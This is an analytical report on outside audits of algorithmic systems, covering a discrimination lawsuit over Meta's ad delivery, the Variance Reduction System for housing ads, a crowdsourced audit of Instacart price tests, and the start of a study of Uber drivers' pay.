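Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court denied the motion in full on 24 July 2025 (*Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*).

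Meta first argued that the Center had not identified consumers who could have sued on their own. The judge held that "Black Facebook and Instagram users in the District" was specific enough, because the consumer law lets public interest organisations sue on behalf of a class of consumers. The ruling matters for outside audits because people rarely know which ads they were not shown.

Meta argued that the court should apply a narrower provision of the Human Rights Act about discriminatory advertisements. The judge answered that this provision covers ads indicating that a business will refuse someone service, and nobody had alleged that the ads did this. On disparate impact, she found that the Center had named a specific practice, the delivery algorithm, and connected it to a racial disparity. She did not decide whether Meta could justify the disparity.

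She also let the deception claim proceed, partly because the law does not require that anyone was actually misled. This is the least convincing part of the order, because Meta had argued that its statements were not misleading, which is a different point from whether they had misled a particular person.

### The Section 230 defence

Meta's broadest defence was Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that prevents courts from treating an online platform as the publisher of content that someone else supplied. The colleges wrote the ads, so Meta argued that the Center was trying to hold it liable for publishing them.

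Judge Williams followed a ruling by a colleague, Neal Kravitz, in the District's own case against Meta over harm to children. Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Section 230 Claim Fails in Bid to Escape Kids Harm Case* (2024) reports that Kravitz read Section 230 as protecting platforms from liability for third-party content but not for their own design features. On this reading, the law protects Meta only if the harm comes from the content of the ads, even if the harm would not have happened without them. The Center objects to how Meta itself chose who saw the ads.

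This reasoning fits the public college ads well, because an ad for Colorado State is harmless and the complaint is that too few Black users see it. It fits less well with the Center's claim that seeing ads for poor-quality colleges harms Black users, because that harm depends partly on what the ads promote. Meta can also argue that deciding who sees an item is what publishers do. Judge Williams noted that neither the US Supreme Court nor D.C.'s highest court had settled the question, so a higher court could still disagree with her.

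Section 230 is still in dispute in the same courthouse, in a case that the Consumer Federation of America brought against Meta over scam ads. Meta filed its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss* (2026) in June 2026. MediaPost's *Consumer Federation Battles Meta Over Scam Ads* (2026) reports that the two sides were still arguing about the law's reach that July.

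### What the Center has won so far

At this stage a judge must assume that the facts in the complaint are true and decide whether they would support a legal claim. Judge Williams therefore accepted for the sake of argument that Meta steers college ads by race. She did not assess the study, and Meta has not yet had to rebut it with data or question its authors before a jury. When she called the Center's case "archetypal", she was describing the allegation, not finding that Meta had discriminated.

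Meta's lawyers said the complaint contained no facts about how many Black users in the District, if any, had received such ads. The judge replied only that this had no bearing on whether the Center could sue. It could matter much more at trial, where the Center would have to connect an experiment on North Carolina voters to people in Washington. Meta's delivery records could show how many Black users in the District received the ads, and the Center can now seek those records.

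The court ordered Meta to answer the complaint by August 2025 and both sides to propose a timetable by September. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an entry from around that time, lists the case as ongoing. No trial, settlement or ruling on the evidence seems to have been reported by late 2026.

### Consumer protection law as a route for audits

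David Brody (2025) argues for this strategy in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case flying under the radar*. He says state consumer laws give campaigners and state attorneys general a way to challenge algorithmic discrimination while the federal government retreats from civil rights enforcement. Brody discloses that he used to lead the legal team that developed the lawsuit, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

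Brody finds precedents in older federal law. In 1968 the Federal Trade Commission ruled that landlords had deceived the public by advertising flats without disclosing that they would not rent to Black tenants. In a 1950 railway segregation case, the Supreme Court held that low average demand from Black passengers did not justify refusing service to one of them. Brody applies this to Meta's defence that it shows people what is relevant to them. Even if Black users click on an ad less on average, he argues, an individual Black user should have the same chance of seeing it.

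The railway comparison is a good answer to the argument from averages, but it has limits. The railway turned away a passenger who wanted a seat. Meta has far fewer ad slots than ads, so every user misses most ads, and the public colleges' ads in the study still reached many Black people. A court might see a 7-point gap as a smaller wrong than a refusal, or a different kind of wrong.

The strategy also depends on features of D.C. law that states may lack. Imana and colleagues describe the Human Rights Act as one of the broadest laws of its kind in the country, and the consumer law has unusually broad rules on who can sue. Brody says a claim of unfair trade practice can survive even if courts weaken disparate impact, because it uses a different legal test. But the Center's first claim takes its disparate impact rule from the Human Rights Act, so that part of the claim would fail in a state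 without such a rule.

The deception claim would be easier to bring in other states, since many ban misleading statements to consumers, but the audit supports it less directly. A paired-ad test shows that the audiences differ by race. To prove deception, the Center would probably have to show that Meta sorts people by race or a stand-in for it, rather than simply responding to what each person has clicked on before. Outsiders can't tell this from delivery figures, so the claim is likely to depend on what Meta must disclose before trial.

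## Housing ads on Facebook after the 2022 settlement

Housing is the only area in which a US court order has required Meta to reduce the skew in its ad delivery. The order ran from June 2022 to June 2026, and during that time researchers used ordinary advertising accounts to test whether the remedy worked.

### How the case came about

In 2016, ProPublica reported that Facebook's targeting tools let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other groups from seeing their ads. Under a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, Facebook stopped offering housing advertisers targeting options that described protected traits. It also modified a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers, and renamed it Special Ad Audience. Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues tested the modified tool from outside the company and found that demographic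 bias persisted.

The US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook in August 2018 about both the targeting and the delivery of housing ads. Ali and colleagues published their paired-ad tests the following year, too late to have prompted the case, but the tests supplied public evidence about delivery while it was pending. The Justice Department took over the case and sued on 21 June 2022. In *United States Attorney Resolves Groundbreaking Suit Against Meta Platforms, Inc*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York called it the Justice Department's first case on algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. The two sides filed a settlement at the same time as the lawsuit, so the government never had to show how far it relied on outside research.

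In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a system that reduces skew by sex and race in their delivery. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act according to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*. The settlement would have lapsed if the two sides had not agreed on how much the system should reduce the skew, which they did in January 2023.

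### How the Variance Reduction System works

The Variance Reduction System compares an ad's eligible audience with its actual audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone in that group who has seen the ad. The system compares the two by counting impressions, and each display of an ad is one impression.

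For a group $g$, the eligible ratio $e_g$ is the group's share of all the ad impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. The delivery ratio $d_g$ is the group's share of this ad's impressions. The variance is

$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|$$

Meta sorts users into two groups by sex, which it takes from their profiles. It sorts them into four groups by race (African American, Hispanic, white and other), which it estimates from surnames and postal areas. If men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50% and women receive 60% of an ad's impressions, the variance is 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience.

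The settlement sets targets for the share of housing ads that must have a variance of at most 10% and the share that must have a variance of at most 5%. It doesn't limit the variance of any single ad. The table shows the targets for ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which the Justice Department (2023) told the court were the vast majority. The last column comes from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the firm that checked Meta's compliance.

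| Ads that must stay within the limit | By April 2023 | From December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance up to 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance up to 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance up to 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

To meet these targets, the system changes the bids that Meta makes on the advertiser's behalf. While a housing ad is running, the system keeps measuring its variance, and a machine-learning model decides whether to raise or lower the bid for particular users. The model's inputs are a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, but not the user's sex or race.

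Suppose too few women are seeing an ad for a flat. In an auction for one woman's attention, the ad is worth 0.8 cents and the best rival ad is worth 1 cent. If the ad's value is proportional to the bid, multiplying the bid by 1.3 makes the ad worth 1.04 cents, so it wins. The system could also lower the bids for men until the ad loses auctions it would have won. Either change reduces the variance, but the first uses up the advertiser's budget faster, and the second by itself only reduces the number of men who see the ad.

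### Impressions and people

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) argues that the settlement's main flaw is that it counts an ad's impressions rather than its reach, the number of different people who see it. In a hypothetical example, an ad has 1,000 impressions, and its eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, who see equally many ads. At first, 600 men and 400 women see the ad once each. The table compares two ways of correcting this imbalance.

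| | Impressions, men / women | People reached, men / women | Variance by impressions | Variance by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 600 / 400 | 600 / 400 | 10% | 10% |
| More women see the ad | 500 / 500 | 500 / 500 | 0% | 0% |
| Fewer women see it, twice each | 500 / 500 | 500 / 250 | 0% | 16.7% |

Both corrections get a perfect score under the settlement, but in the last row, 150 fewer women have seen the ad than before the correction, and the imbalance between men and women is worse. Imana and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which 100 men see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times. They recommend measuring variance by reach.

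A related problem is that the baseline gives more weight to people who see more ads. If the women in an evenly divided audience see twice as many ads as the men, the eligible ratio for women is 67%, and an ad shown once each to equal numbers of men and women has a variance of about 17%. This weighting is defensible, because a platform can show an ad only to people who are using it. But it makes the target depend on how much time people spend on Facebook as well as on who they are.

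Another weakness is that every ad counts equally towards the targets, however many people see it. Meta could apply the system to small campaigns and let the largest ones miss the limits. To estimate how much this might matter, Imana and colleagues used public data on about 33,000 political ads with 1.3 billion impressions in total. The race target lets 19% of ads exceed a variance of 10%. If those were the largest ads, they would account for 79% of all impressions, compared with about 19% if they were a random selection. The calculation assumes that spending on housing ads is similarly concentrated. It shows what the settlement permits, but gives no evidence that Meta has done this.

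### Testing the system with an advertiser's account

To measure the system's effect, the researchers needed to run the same ad with and without it. They couldn't do this with housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to label them and the label turns the system on. So they ran two copies of ads for other things, one labelled as housing and one unlabelled. The ads were for a hair product, golf, insurance, a financial product, and two of the public universities from their earlier college study.

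Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and targeted a list of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The team tested each of the six ads on three sets of voters, once for sex and once for race, which made 36 pairs. The two copies in a pair went to different lists so that they wouldn't bid against each other. But this removed one of the strengths of a normal paired-ad test, because rival advertisers may have competed harder for one list than for the other.

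Outsiders can't see the eligible ratios Meta uses, so the team estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of all the copies that ran with the system on. This gave 42% Black and 58% white, and 45% men and 55% women. Against these estimates, the variance by race in all 18 pairs was above 10% for the copy run without the system and below 10% for the copy run with it. In 15 pairs, the system brought it below 5%. There was less variance by sex to correct, since 15 of the 18 copies run without the system were already below 5%.

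The baseline is partly circular because it assumes that the system steers ads towards the right mix. If the system had steered every ad towards the same wrong mix, the test would still have recorded low variance. But averaging can't make the individual audiences similar, and with the system on, ads for golf and for a hair product went to audiences with nearly the same racial mix. The researchers also found an innocent explanation for why the mix wasn't 50:50. Meta could match more of the listed voters to accounts in some groups than in others. The system therefore does seem to do what the settlement required.

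But the labelled copies reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12.02% more. These figures largely reflect the same effect, since spreading a fixed budget over 9.82% fewer people raises the cost per person by about 11%. Imana and colleagues give the averages without confidence intervals, and some of the difference in any one pair may come from the separate lists. Chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern, though, because most of the pairs moved in the same direction.

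In the three tests for race using the hair product ad, the number of Black people who saw it fell by 113, 268 and 221 when the system was on. The number of white people rose by 165, fell by 36 and rose by 41. In the three tests for sex, fewer women and fewer men saw the ad every time. Researchers call this levelling down, meaning that a system reduces a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other one. Nothing in the settlement prevents it. A landlord with one flat to let may not miss a tenth of the audience, but a narrower gap doesn't help a person looking for a home if their own chance of seeing the ad hasn't improved.

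### Job and credit ads

Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts* quotes the company as planning the extension for the year after the housing launch. The researchers tested it by running the hair product ad again with job and credit labels.

Black people received 60–65% of the ad's impressions when it had no label, 43–44% with the housing label, and 55–60% with the job or credit label. The variance under the job and credit labels stayed above the 10% limit for housing and was close to what the team saw without the system. The test covered only one ad and three audiences, so it can't show how the system treats job ads in general, but it gives reason to doubt that job seekers get the same protection as people looking for housing. Meta has no legal duty to meet the housing targets for job ads.

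### Splitting the budget

Imana and colleagues used a much simpler method to test whether a more balanced audience has to mean less reach. They split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign that used Meta's system. They ran 36 of these comparisons with the same six ads. In the vast majority, the split campaigns reached more Black people, more white people, more women and more men, at a lower cost per person.

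The result is good evidence that Meta's system wastes some of the advertiser's money, but splitting campaigns isn't a ready replacement. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal impressions, so a split campaign could reach more people and still miss the settlement's targets. Housing advertisers also couldn't split their campaigns this way with Meta's own targeting options, because the settlement bars options that describe protected traits. Meta could do the splitting for them, using the estimates of race it already makes. The researchers suggest that Meta could also cover part of the cost, or make sure correcting an ad's audience never reduces its total impressions.

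### What the official reviewer could check

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the settlement's independent reviewer and paid its fees. The Justice Department agreed to the choice. Every four months, Meta sent Guidehouse a table of housing ads with the impressions for each group. Guidehouse recalculated the variance of each ad and the share of ads within each limit. For May to August 2024, its results matched Meta's exactly, and Meta had met every target.

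Guidehouse's checks went somewhat further than Imana and colleagues suggest when they describe them as little more than repeating Meta's arithmetic. Guidehouse also invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads, and had Meta run its methods for sampling audiences and estimating race on them, to see whether those methods worked as described. It then recalculated the real results, assuming that every ad with doubtful data had failed. In the worst case, the share of ads within the 10% limit for race fell from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target of 80.1% for ads with at least 300 impressions.

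All the real impression counts came from Meta. Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs, and the settlement entitled it only to what it needed to verify the agreed targets. The official review therefore could not have found the fall in reach or the rise in cost that the outside test found.

The outside test was also more reliable on race, because it used the race recorded in the voter file. Meta assigns a race when its estimated probability passes 50%. In the researchers' earlier work, only about half of the North Carolina voters labelled Black at that threshold were Black. If Meta's estimates are similarly inaccurate, real gaps will often be larger than the ones it reports. Meta also adds random noise to its counts to protect users' privacy, and doesn't disclose how much in its public documentation.

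Guidehouse had the impressions for each ad, so it could have checked whether large campaigns missed the limits more often than small ones. Only Meta has the records needed to determine the true eligible ratios, how many different people in each group saw real housing ads, and what the system cost the landlords and agents who paid for those ads. The outside test also had to assume that the housing label changes nothing else about how Meta delivers an ad, which only Meta can confirm.

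The settlement expired on 27 June 2026, ending Meta's duty to report. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department seems to have said publicly whether the system is still running. Outsiders could investigate by rerunning the original 36 pairs of ads, which would cost about $1,440.

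## Grocery prices on Instacart

Facebook tells advertisers who saw their ads, so one person with an advertising account can audit ad delivery. A shopper on a grocery app sees only their own price, so many shoppers have to look up the same item at the same time to find out whether their prices differ. In September 2025, three American organisations ran a crowdsourced audit of this kind on the grocery platform Instacart: Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for consumers; the economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative; and the nonprofit journalism organisation More Perfect Union.

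Instacart takes online orders for supermarkets, and its gig workers usually collect and deliver the goods. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software lets retailers test different prices on different shoppers. Instacart told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment" and that the price changes each shopper saw were negligible.

### How the groups ran the test

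Consumer Reports emailed members who had joined its earlier research projects, and the groups also recruited through social media and More Perfect Union's membership. The volunteers were not representative of the US population, and all of them could manage a video call and a shopping app at the same time. Consumer Reports had also told them in its invitation, *Grocery Pricing*, that AI tools might charge people different prices. This priming would be a serious flaw in an opinion survey, but it matters much less here because a volunteer's expectations don't change the price on the screen.

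Four of the five tests took place on video calls, each covering one store: a Safeway in Seattle, a Safeway in Washington, D.C., and Target stores in Saint Paul, Minnesota, and North Canton, Ohio. Researchers helped participants open an Instacart account if they needed one, enter the store's address and choose in-store pickup, so that delivery couldn't affect the prices. For Target, participants gave the store as the delivery address. Everyone then added the same 18 to 20 items, in the same sizes, to their cart. At the end of the hour, they took screenshots of the prices and filled in a survey about themselves, but didn't have to buy anything.

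For the fifth test, participants shopped on their own devices in the same conference room, about a mile from another Washington Safeway, so differences in location could not explain any differences in price. The results looked the same as those from the video calls.

Although 437 people sent in data, the analysis uses data from only 193, 179 from the video calls and 14 from the conference room. Some volunteers refused to create an account or had trouble with the screenshots. Others had items missing or had picked the wrong store, quantity or size, such as an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of an 8.9-ounce one. Keeping those mistakes would have created false price differences, so the groups were right to remove them. The removals would bias the results only if people who saw unusual prices were more likely to make mistakes, and there's no obvious reason to expect that. But the final sample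 has only about 39 people per store, which is smaller than the 437 in the groups' summary suggests.

### Why everyone shopped at once

Grocery prices change for ordinary reasons, such as the end of a sale or a rise in the supplier's price. When everyone checks the same store at the same time, such changes affect all of them, so they can't explain why two shoppers see different prices. Paired-ad tests run both ads at the same time for the same reason.

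Each session lasted an hour, so prices could have changed partway through, but that wouldn't fully explain the differences between shoppers. One change could produce two prices for an item, but one Washington Safeway had five prices for a dozen eggs, which would take four changes within the hour. Price changes also wouldn't explain why shoppers fell into distinct groups. In Saint Paul, nearly everyone belonged to one of seven groups, and shoppers in the same group saw identical prices for every item. Instacart has since confirmed that it was running price tests.

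### What the shoppers saw

Shoppers saw more than one price for 74% of the items. For those items, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79. The table gives the lowest and highest totals the groups list for each store's basket.

| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
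| Safeway, Washington, D.C. | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington, D.C. (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |

The simple average of these gaps is 6.3%. The groups report about 7%, possibly because they gave more weight to the larger tests. Basket totals varied less than the prices of single items because some items had only one price, and a shopper who saw a high price for one item could see a low price for another. One shopper with the cheapest basket saw the highest prices for peanut butter and carrots.

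In some cases, shoppers saw the same price but different discounts. All the Seattle shoppers could buy a box of Premium saltine crackers for $3.99, but Instacart displayed the "original" price as $5.93 to some of them and as $5.99 or $6.69 to others, so the apparent discount ranged from 33% to 40%. This got less attention than the egg prices, but it may be the bigger legal problem for Instacart, since guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, already treats a discount from a fictitious original price as deceptive.

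In November 2025, 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers on Instacart and found signs of similar experiments at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts Farmers Market. The groups left this check out of their averages. Finding no signs at the other retailers is only weak evidence that they weren't running experiments. If a retailer was testing prices on a fifth of its items, for example, there was a 64% chance ($0.8^2$) that neither product was among them.

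### How many shoppers a test needs

Suppose a share $q$ of users see one price for an item and everyone else sees another. A group of $n$ shoppers will notice nothing if none of them sees the first price, or if all of them do. If the platform assigns prices at random, the chance of this is

$$(1-q)^n + q^n$$

In Seattle, 8% of the shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $3.99, and the rest saw higher prices. If we treat the higher prices as one price for simplicity, two friends comparing their phones would see the same price 85% of the time ($0.92^2 + 0.08^2$). The table shows how this chance falls as the group grows.

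| Shoppers | Price shown to 8% of users | Price shown to 25% | Price shown to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 63% | 50% |
| 5 | 66% | 24% | 6% |
| 14 | 31% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 45 | 2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

A group needs at least 36 shoppers to have less than a 5% chance of missing a price shown to 8% of customers. The video calls were large enough, with about 45 usable shoppers each. The conference-room test had only 14, so it could easily have missed a rare price, though it was useful for ruling out location as the cause of price differences. A long shopping list also helps, because each item the platform tests separately gives the group another chance to spot a difference.

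### Price experiments and personalised prices

In a price experiment, a company shows different prices to randomly chosen groups of customers to find out how price affects sales. With personalised pricing, often called surveillance pricing, the company uses data about a person to set that person's price. The two can look identical in a screenshot, and both can look like dynamic pricing, in which the price follows supply and demand.

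Instacart says this was a price experiment in which it randomly assigned customers to groups by product category and store, then showed some customers slightly higher prices than before and others slightly lower ones. It denies that it or its retail partners used personal, demographic or individual behavioural data to set item prices.

The groups' own analysis fits this account. They compared average prices between shoppers of different ages, races, genders and incomes, and between frequent and infrequent users of Instacart. They also ran regressions, which estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others fixed. For individual items, the model has roughly this form:

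$$p_{ij} = a_j + b\,u_i + c \cdot x_i + e_{ij}$$

$p_{ij}$ is the price of item $j$ for shopper $i$, and $a_j$ is a baseline for each item, so the model compares prices only within the same item. $u_i$ indicates whether the shopper had used Instacart before, $x_i$ contains the shopper's demographic traits, and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining variation. If Instacart had charged richer shoppers more, the income coefficient in $c$ would be clearly above zero. The estimates for past use and demographics were small and not statistically significant.

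A null result from 193 people can't exclude every kind of personalisation. In a video call with 45 shoppers and basket totals as spread out as those in North Canton, the average totals of two equal halves would have to differ by roughly 1.5% to be statistically significant. Pooling all five tests would lower this threshold to about 0.7%. So the analysis would probably have caught a large markup for a group such as higher earners, but it could have missed a small one, or one aimed at a few people. The groups also didn't ask the Safeway shoppers about their shopping history, so the result on past use comes only from the two Target stores. They could test only the traits in their survey, while a retailer might care more about whether someone is new to a brand or lives near a competitor.

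Gardner and Gedye (2026), in *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation for two of the groups, are more suspicious. They point out that patents held by Instacart and Eversight mention purchase history, age, gender, household size and income. Instacart said the patents use broad language to keep its options open. A patent shows what a company has thought of doing, which is a good reason to test for it but weak evidence that the company does it. Instacart did acknowledge that food brands advertising on its platform may use behavioural data to decide on discounts and promotional offers. A personalised discount has much the same effect as a personalised price, so Instacart's denial covers less than it first seems to.

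In *Instacart Didn't Read Your Mind. It Ran an A/B Test*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, the economist Brian Albrecht criticised the groups for blurring these categories. He is right that the study found no evidence of prices based on personal traits, and the presentation's phrase "systematic discrimination" goes further than the data. But people can object to paying more than the next customer even if the higher price was assigned at random. Consumer Reports surveyed 2,240 American adults that September, and 72% of the recent Instacart users among them didn't want the company to charge people different prices for any reason.

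A sock-puppet audit would be a better way to look for personalisation. The auditor could create accounts, assign each account one of two purchase histories at random, and have them all shop at the same time. A consistent price difference between the two groups would then have to come from the purchase history.

### The $1,200 figure

The study's most widely repeated figure is $1,200, the amount these price differences could cost a family each year. The groups took Instacart's estimate that a household of four spends $363 per person per month on groceries, or $17,424 a year, and multiplied it by 7% to get $1,220.

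But the 7% is roughly the gap between the most and least expensive baskets. To lose $1,200, a family would have to get the highest total every time and be compared with a family that always got the lowest. It would also have to buy all its groceries through Instacart, from stores that were running tests all year. The summary's description of a "cost swing" of about $1,200 is defensible, but the main text's claim that an affected household will spend roughly that much extra doesn't follow.

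In North Canton, about 63% of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, $84.43 or $84.81, while 21% saw $87.91 and 13% saw $90.47. The average was about $86, or 2% above the lowest. That difference comes to about $340 a year, based on Instacart's estimate of grocery spending. In Seattle, 92% of shoppers saw more than the lowest total. If the three totals that the groups list were the only ones, the average there was at least 4.4% above the lowest, or about $770 a year.

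Even these smaller figures don't measure overcharges, because the lowest price may have been a temporary discount. Measuring an overcharge requires knowing what shoppers would have paid without the experiment, and the groups had no record of that. Gardner and Gedye contrast the 92% from Seattle with Instacart's statement that most customers see the standard price, but both can be true. For the Wheat Thins, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price, $4.89. Only Instacart and Safeway know whether that was the standard price, with a discount for everyone else, or a markup on a lower standard price.

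Instacart called the $1,200 claim "completely wrong", and its main objection is sound, because the groups extrapolated from a short test to a full year by assuming that a shopper would consistently be unlucky with prices. They also didn't need the figure, since the finding that nearly three-quarters of the items had several prices at once doesn't depend on it.

### What the test changed

The groups published their findings on 9 December 2025. Instacart had already told them it had stopped its price tests at Target, which were unusual. Target said it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart was copying Target's public prices and adding an amount to cover its own costs, and it had been testing how much to add.

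On 22 December, within two weeks of the audit's publication, Instacart ended all item price tests on its platform. It cited the past weeks' coverage and customer feedback, and said the tests had fallen short of customers' expectations. Given that timing and explanation, this is the clearest effect of the audit. Instacart promised that two families shopping for the same items at the same store and time would now see the same prices, which volunteers could check by repeating the sessions. Retailers can still charge different prices at different stores. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* reports that retailers and brands can also still test promotions and discounts on Instacart's customers, so the varying "original" prices may remain.

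The audit probably also prompted a federal investigation. On 16 December, Consumer Reports asked the FTC to investigate and sent it a petition signed by 41,990 people. A day later, a group of senators cited the study in a letter (Office of Senator Klobuchar, 2025). The same day, Reuters reported that the FTC had sent Instacart a civil investigative demand, legally ordering it to hand over information about Eversight (summarised in Vimal, 2025, *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool*). The FTC would not confirm an investigation, but told Consumer Reports that it was "disturbed by what we have read in the press" about Instacart's pricing.

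In the same week, on 18 December, Instacart agreed to pay $60 million in refunds in an FTC case about delivery fees, refunds and paid memberships. The case was unrelated to the audit.

In January 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked Instacart for information about its pricing and its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. The audit may have helped draw her attention to the company, but she relied on a state law that predated the audit. The law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to disclose when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price. James said Instacart had hidden its disclosure behind fine print.

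### Federal policy on personalised prices

When the FTC proposed a policy on personalised pricing on 19 August 2026, Groundwork Collaborative linked it to its own investigation, noting in *Groundwork's President and CEO Reacts to FTC's New Personalized Pricing Enforcement Proposal* (2026) that the announcement followed that work. The order of events is correct, but the FTC's interest in the subject predates the investigation. In July 2024, the agency ordered eight companies, most of them suppliers of pricing technology, to explain how they used customer data. *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of 'personalized pricing'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the agency's first findings, in January 2025, described tools that could draw on a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The 2026 proposal doesn't cite the Instacart test, and mentions Instacart only in a footnote about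 the refunds.

The FTC accepts in *Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) that it has no power to ban personalised pricing outright. It would instead treat hidden personalisation as a likely violation of the existing ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Where shoppers expect everyone to get the same price, a business should disclose that the price is personalised, on what basis, and what types of data it used. One of the FTC's examples is a grocery chain that charges a customer more for milk because data shows that several children live in the house. The commissioners approved the proposal 2–0. The extended deadline for comments is 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026).

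If Instacart's account is accurate, this policy would not have required it to disclose its tests, because random prices use no personal data. That is odd, since the FTC bases the policy on shoppers' expectation that everyone at the same place and time sees the same price, and random pricing violates that expectation too.

On 28 October 2026, the FTC ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices: Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart. It is also studying whether personal data affects workers' pay at the ride and delivery companies. This is a market study and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, according to Faye James (2026), in *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*. Each company has 45 days from receiving the order to describe the data, tools and procedures it uses. The answers could show which data goes into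 a price, which the volunteers couldn't see. Instacart, Delta and JetBlue denied using personal data to set individual prices, according to Durbin (2026), in *FTC orders Walmart, Delta and others to share how they use personal data*.

### State laws

States have gone further than the FTC. The table is based mainly on *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (Lent, Bershteyn and colleagues, 2026).

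| State | What the law does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Requires disclosure when an algorithm uses personal data to set a price | In force since November 2025 |
| New York | Bans surveillance pricing | Passed in June 2026, awaiting the governor's decision |
| Maryland | Bars food retailers and delivery services from using personal data to set higher food prices | In force since 1 October 2026 |
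| Connecticut | Bans personalised pricing by retailers and delivery services, and requires other businesses to disclose it | In force from July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Bans personalised pricing of groceries and lets consumers sue | In force from August 2027 |

New York State's ban was still awaiting the governor's decision on 19 November 2026. Business groups wanted a veto, and the attorney general's office was arguing against them (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The New York City Council approved its own ban that month, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*.

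It is unclear how much the audit contributed to these laws. Maryland's covers the kind of business the volunteers tested, and it passed less than five months after the findings came out. The study also gave legislators a vivid example, which a Pennsylvania state senator cited when announcing a bill. But before the Instacart results came out, legislators in Colorado, Georgia, Illinois and California had already introduced bills on surveillance pricing, and California's had been narrowed to grocery stores.

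The bans also target a practice that the audit did not find. Maryland's law applies when a seller uses personal data to raise the price of food, so a random price test like the one Instacart describes would remain legal there. Proving a violation would require evidence that personal data produced the higher price, and comparing shoppers' screenshots can't establish that on its own.

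## Drivers' pay on Uber

The volunteers who tested Instacart could all look up the same eggs at the same time, but Uber drivers do different trips, so they can't easily compare pay. They also don't see what the passenger pays, and Uber bars them from asking. In the EU and the UK, drivers can legally demand the data Uber holds on them by making a data subject access request. This right comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK kept in its own version after Brexit.

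The largest audit based on such requests is *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, by Reuben Binns, Jake Stein and colleagues at the University of Oxford. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps gig workers get their data, and pooled the records of 258 UK drivers, covering over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

The drivers' main concern was dynamic pricing, which Uber introduced in London in February 2023 and had extended across the UK by that summer. Before that, Uber kept a fixed percentage of each fare, first 20% and later 25%. Now it sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, so its take rate (the share of the fare it keeps) varies.

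### From access request to shared dataset

A driver signs an affidavit that allows Worker Info Exchange to request and receive their data from Uber. Uber typically sends back 40 to 45 files, about 35 of them data tables from different parts of its internal systems. To work out what the fields meant, the researchers spent time in the organisation's office with Uber's guide to the data, the drivers' weekly earnings reports and the drivers themselves. They then wrote a program to clean and join the tables. It ran on an office laptop that only one senior member of staff could use, because the files can record nearly a decade of someone's working life.

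Before pooling the records, the team pseudonymised them by removing names and email addresses and replacing each driver's ID with a hash, a code that is hard to turn back into the original. The researchers could then follow one driver's trips over the years without knowing who the driver was, and the driver or Worker Info Exchange could still find the right record.

Drivers also helped choose the questions. At a workshop, 15 of them discussed early charts of their data. Several suspected that Uber was taking more than 25%, since it had stopped showing passengers' fares in their weekly reports. Others said they were waiting longer for jobs because Uber had recruited too many drivers.

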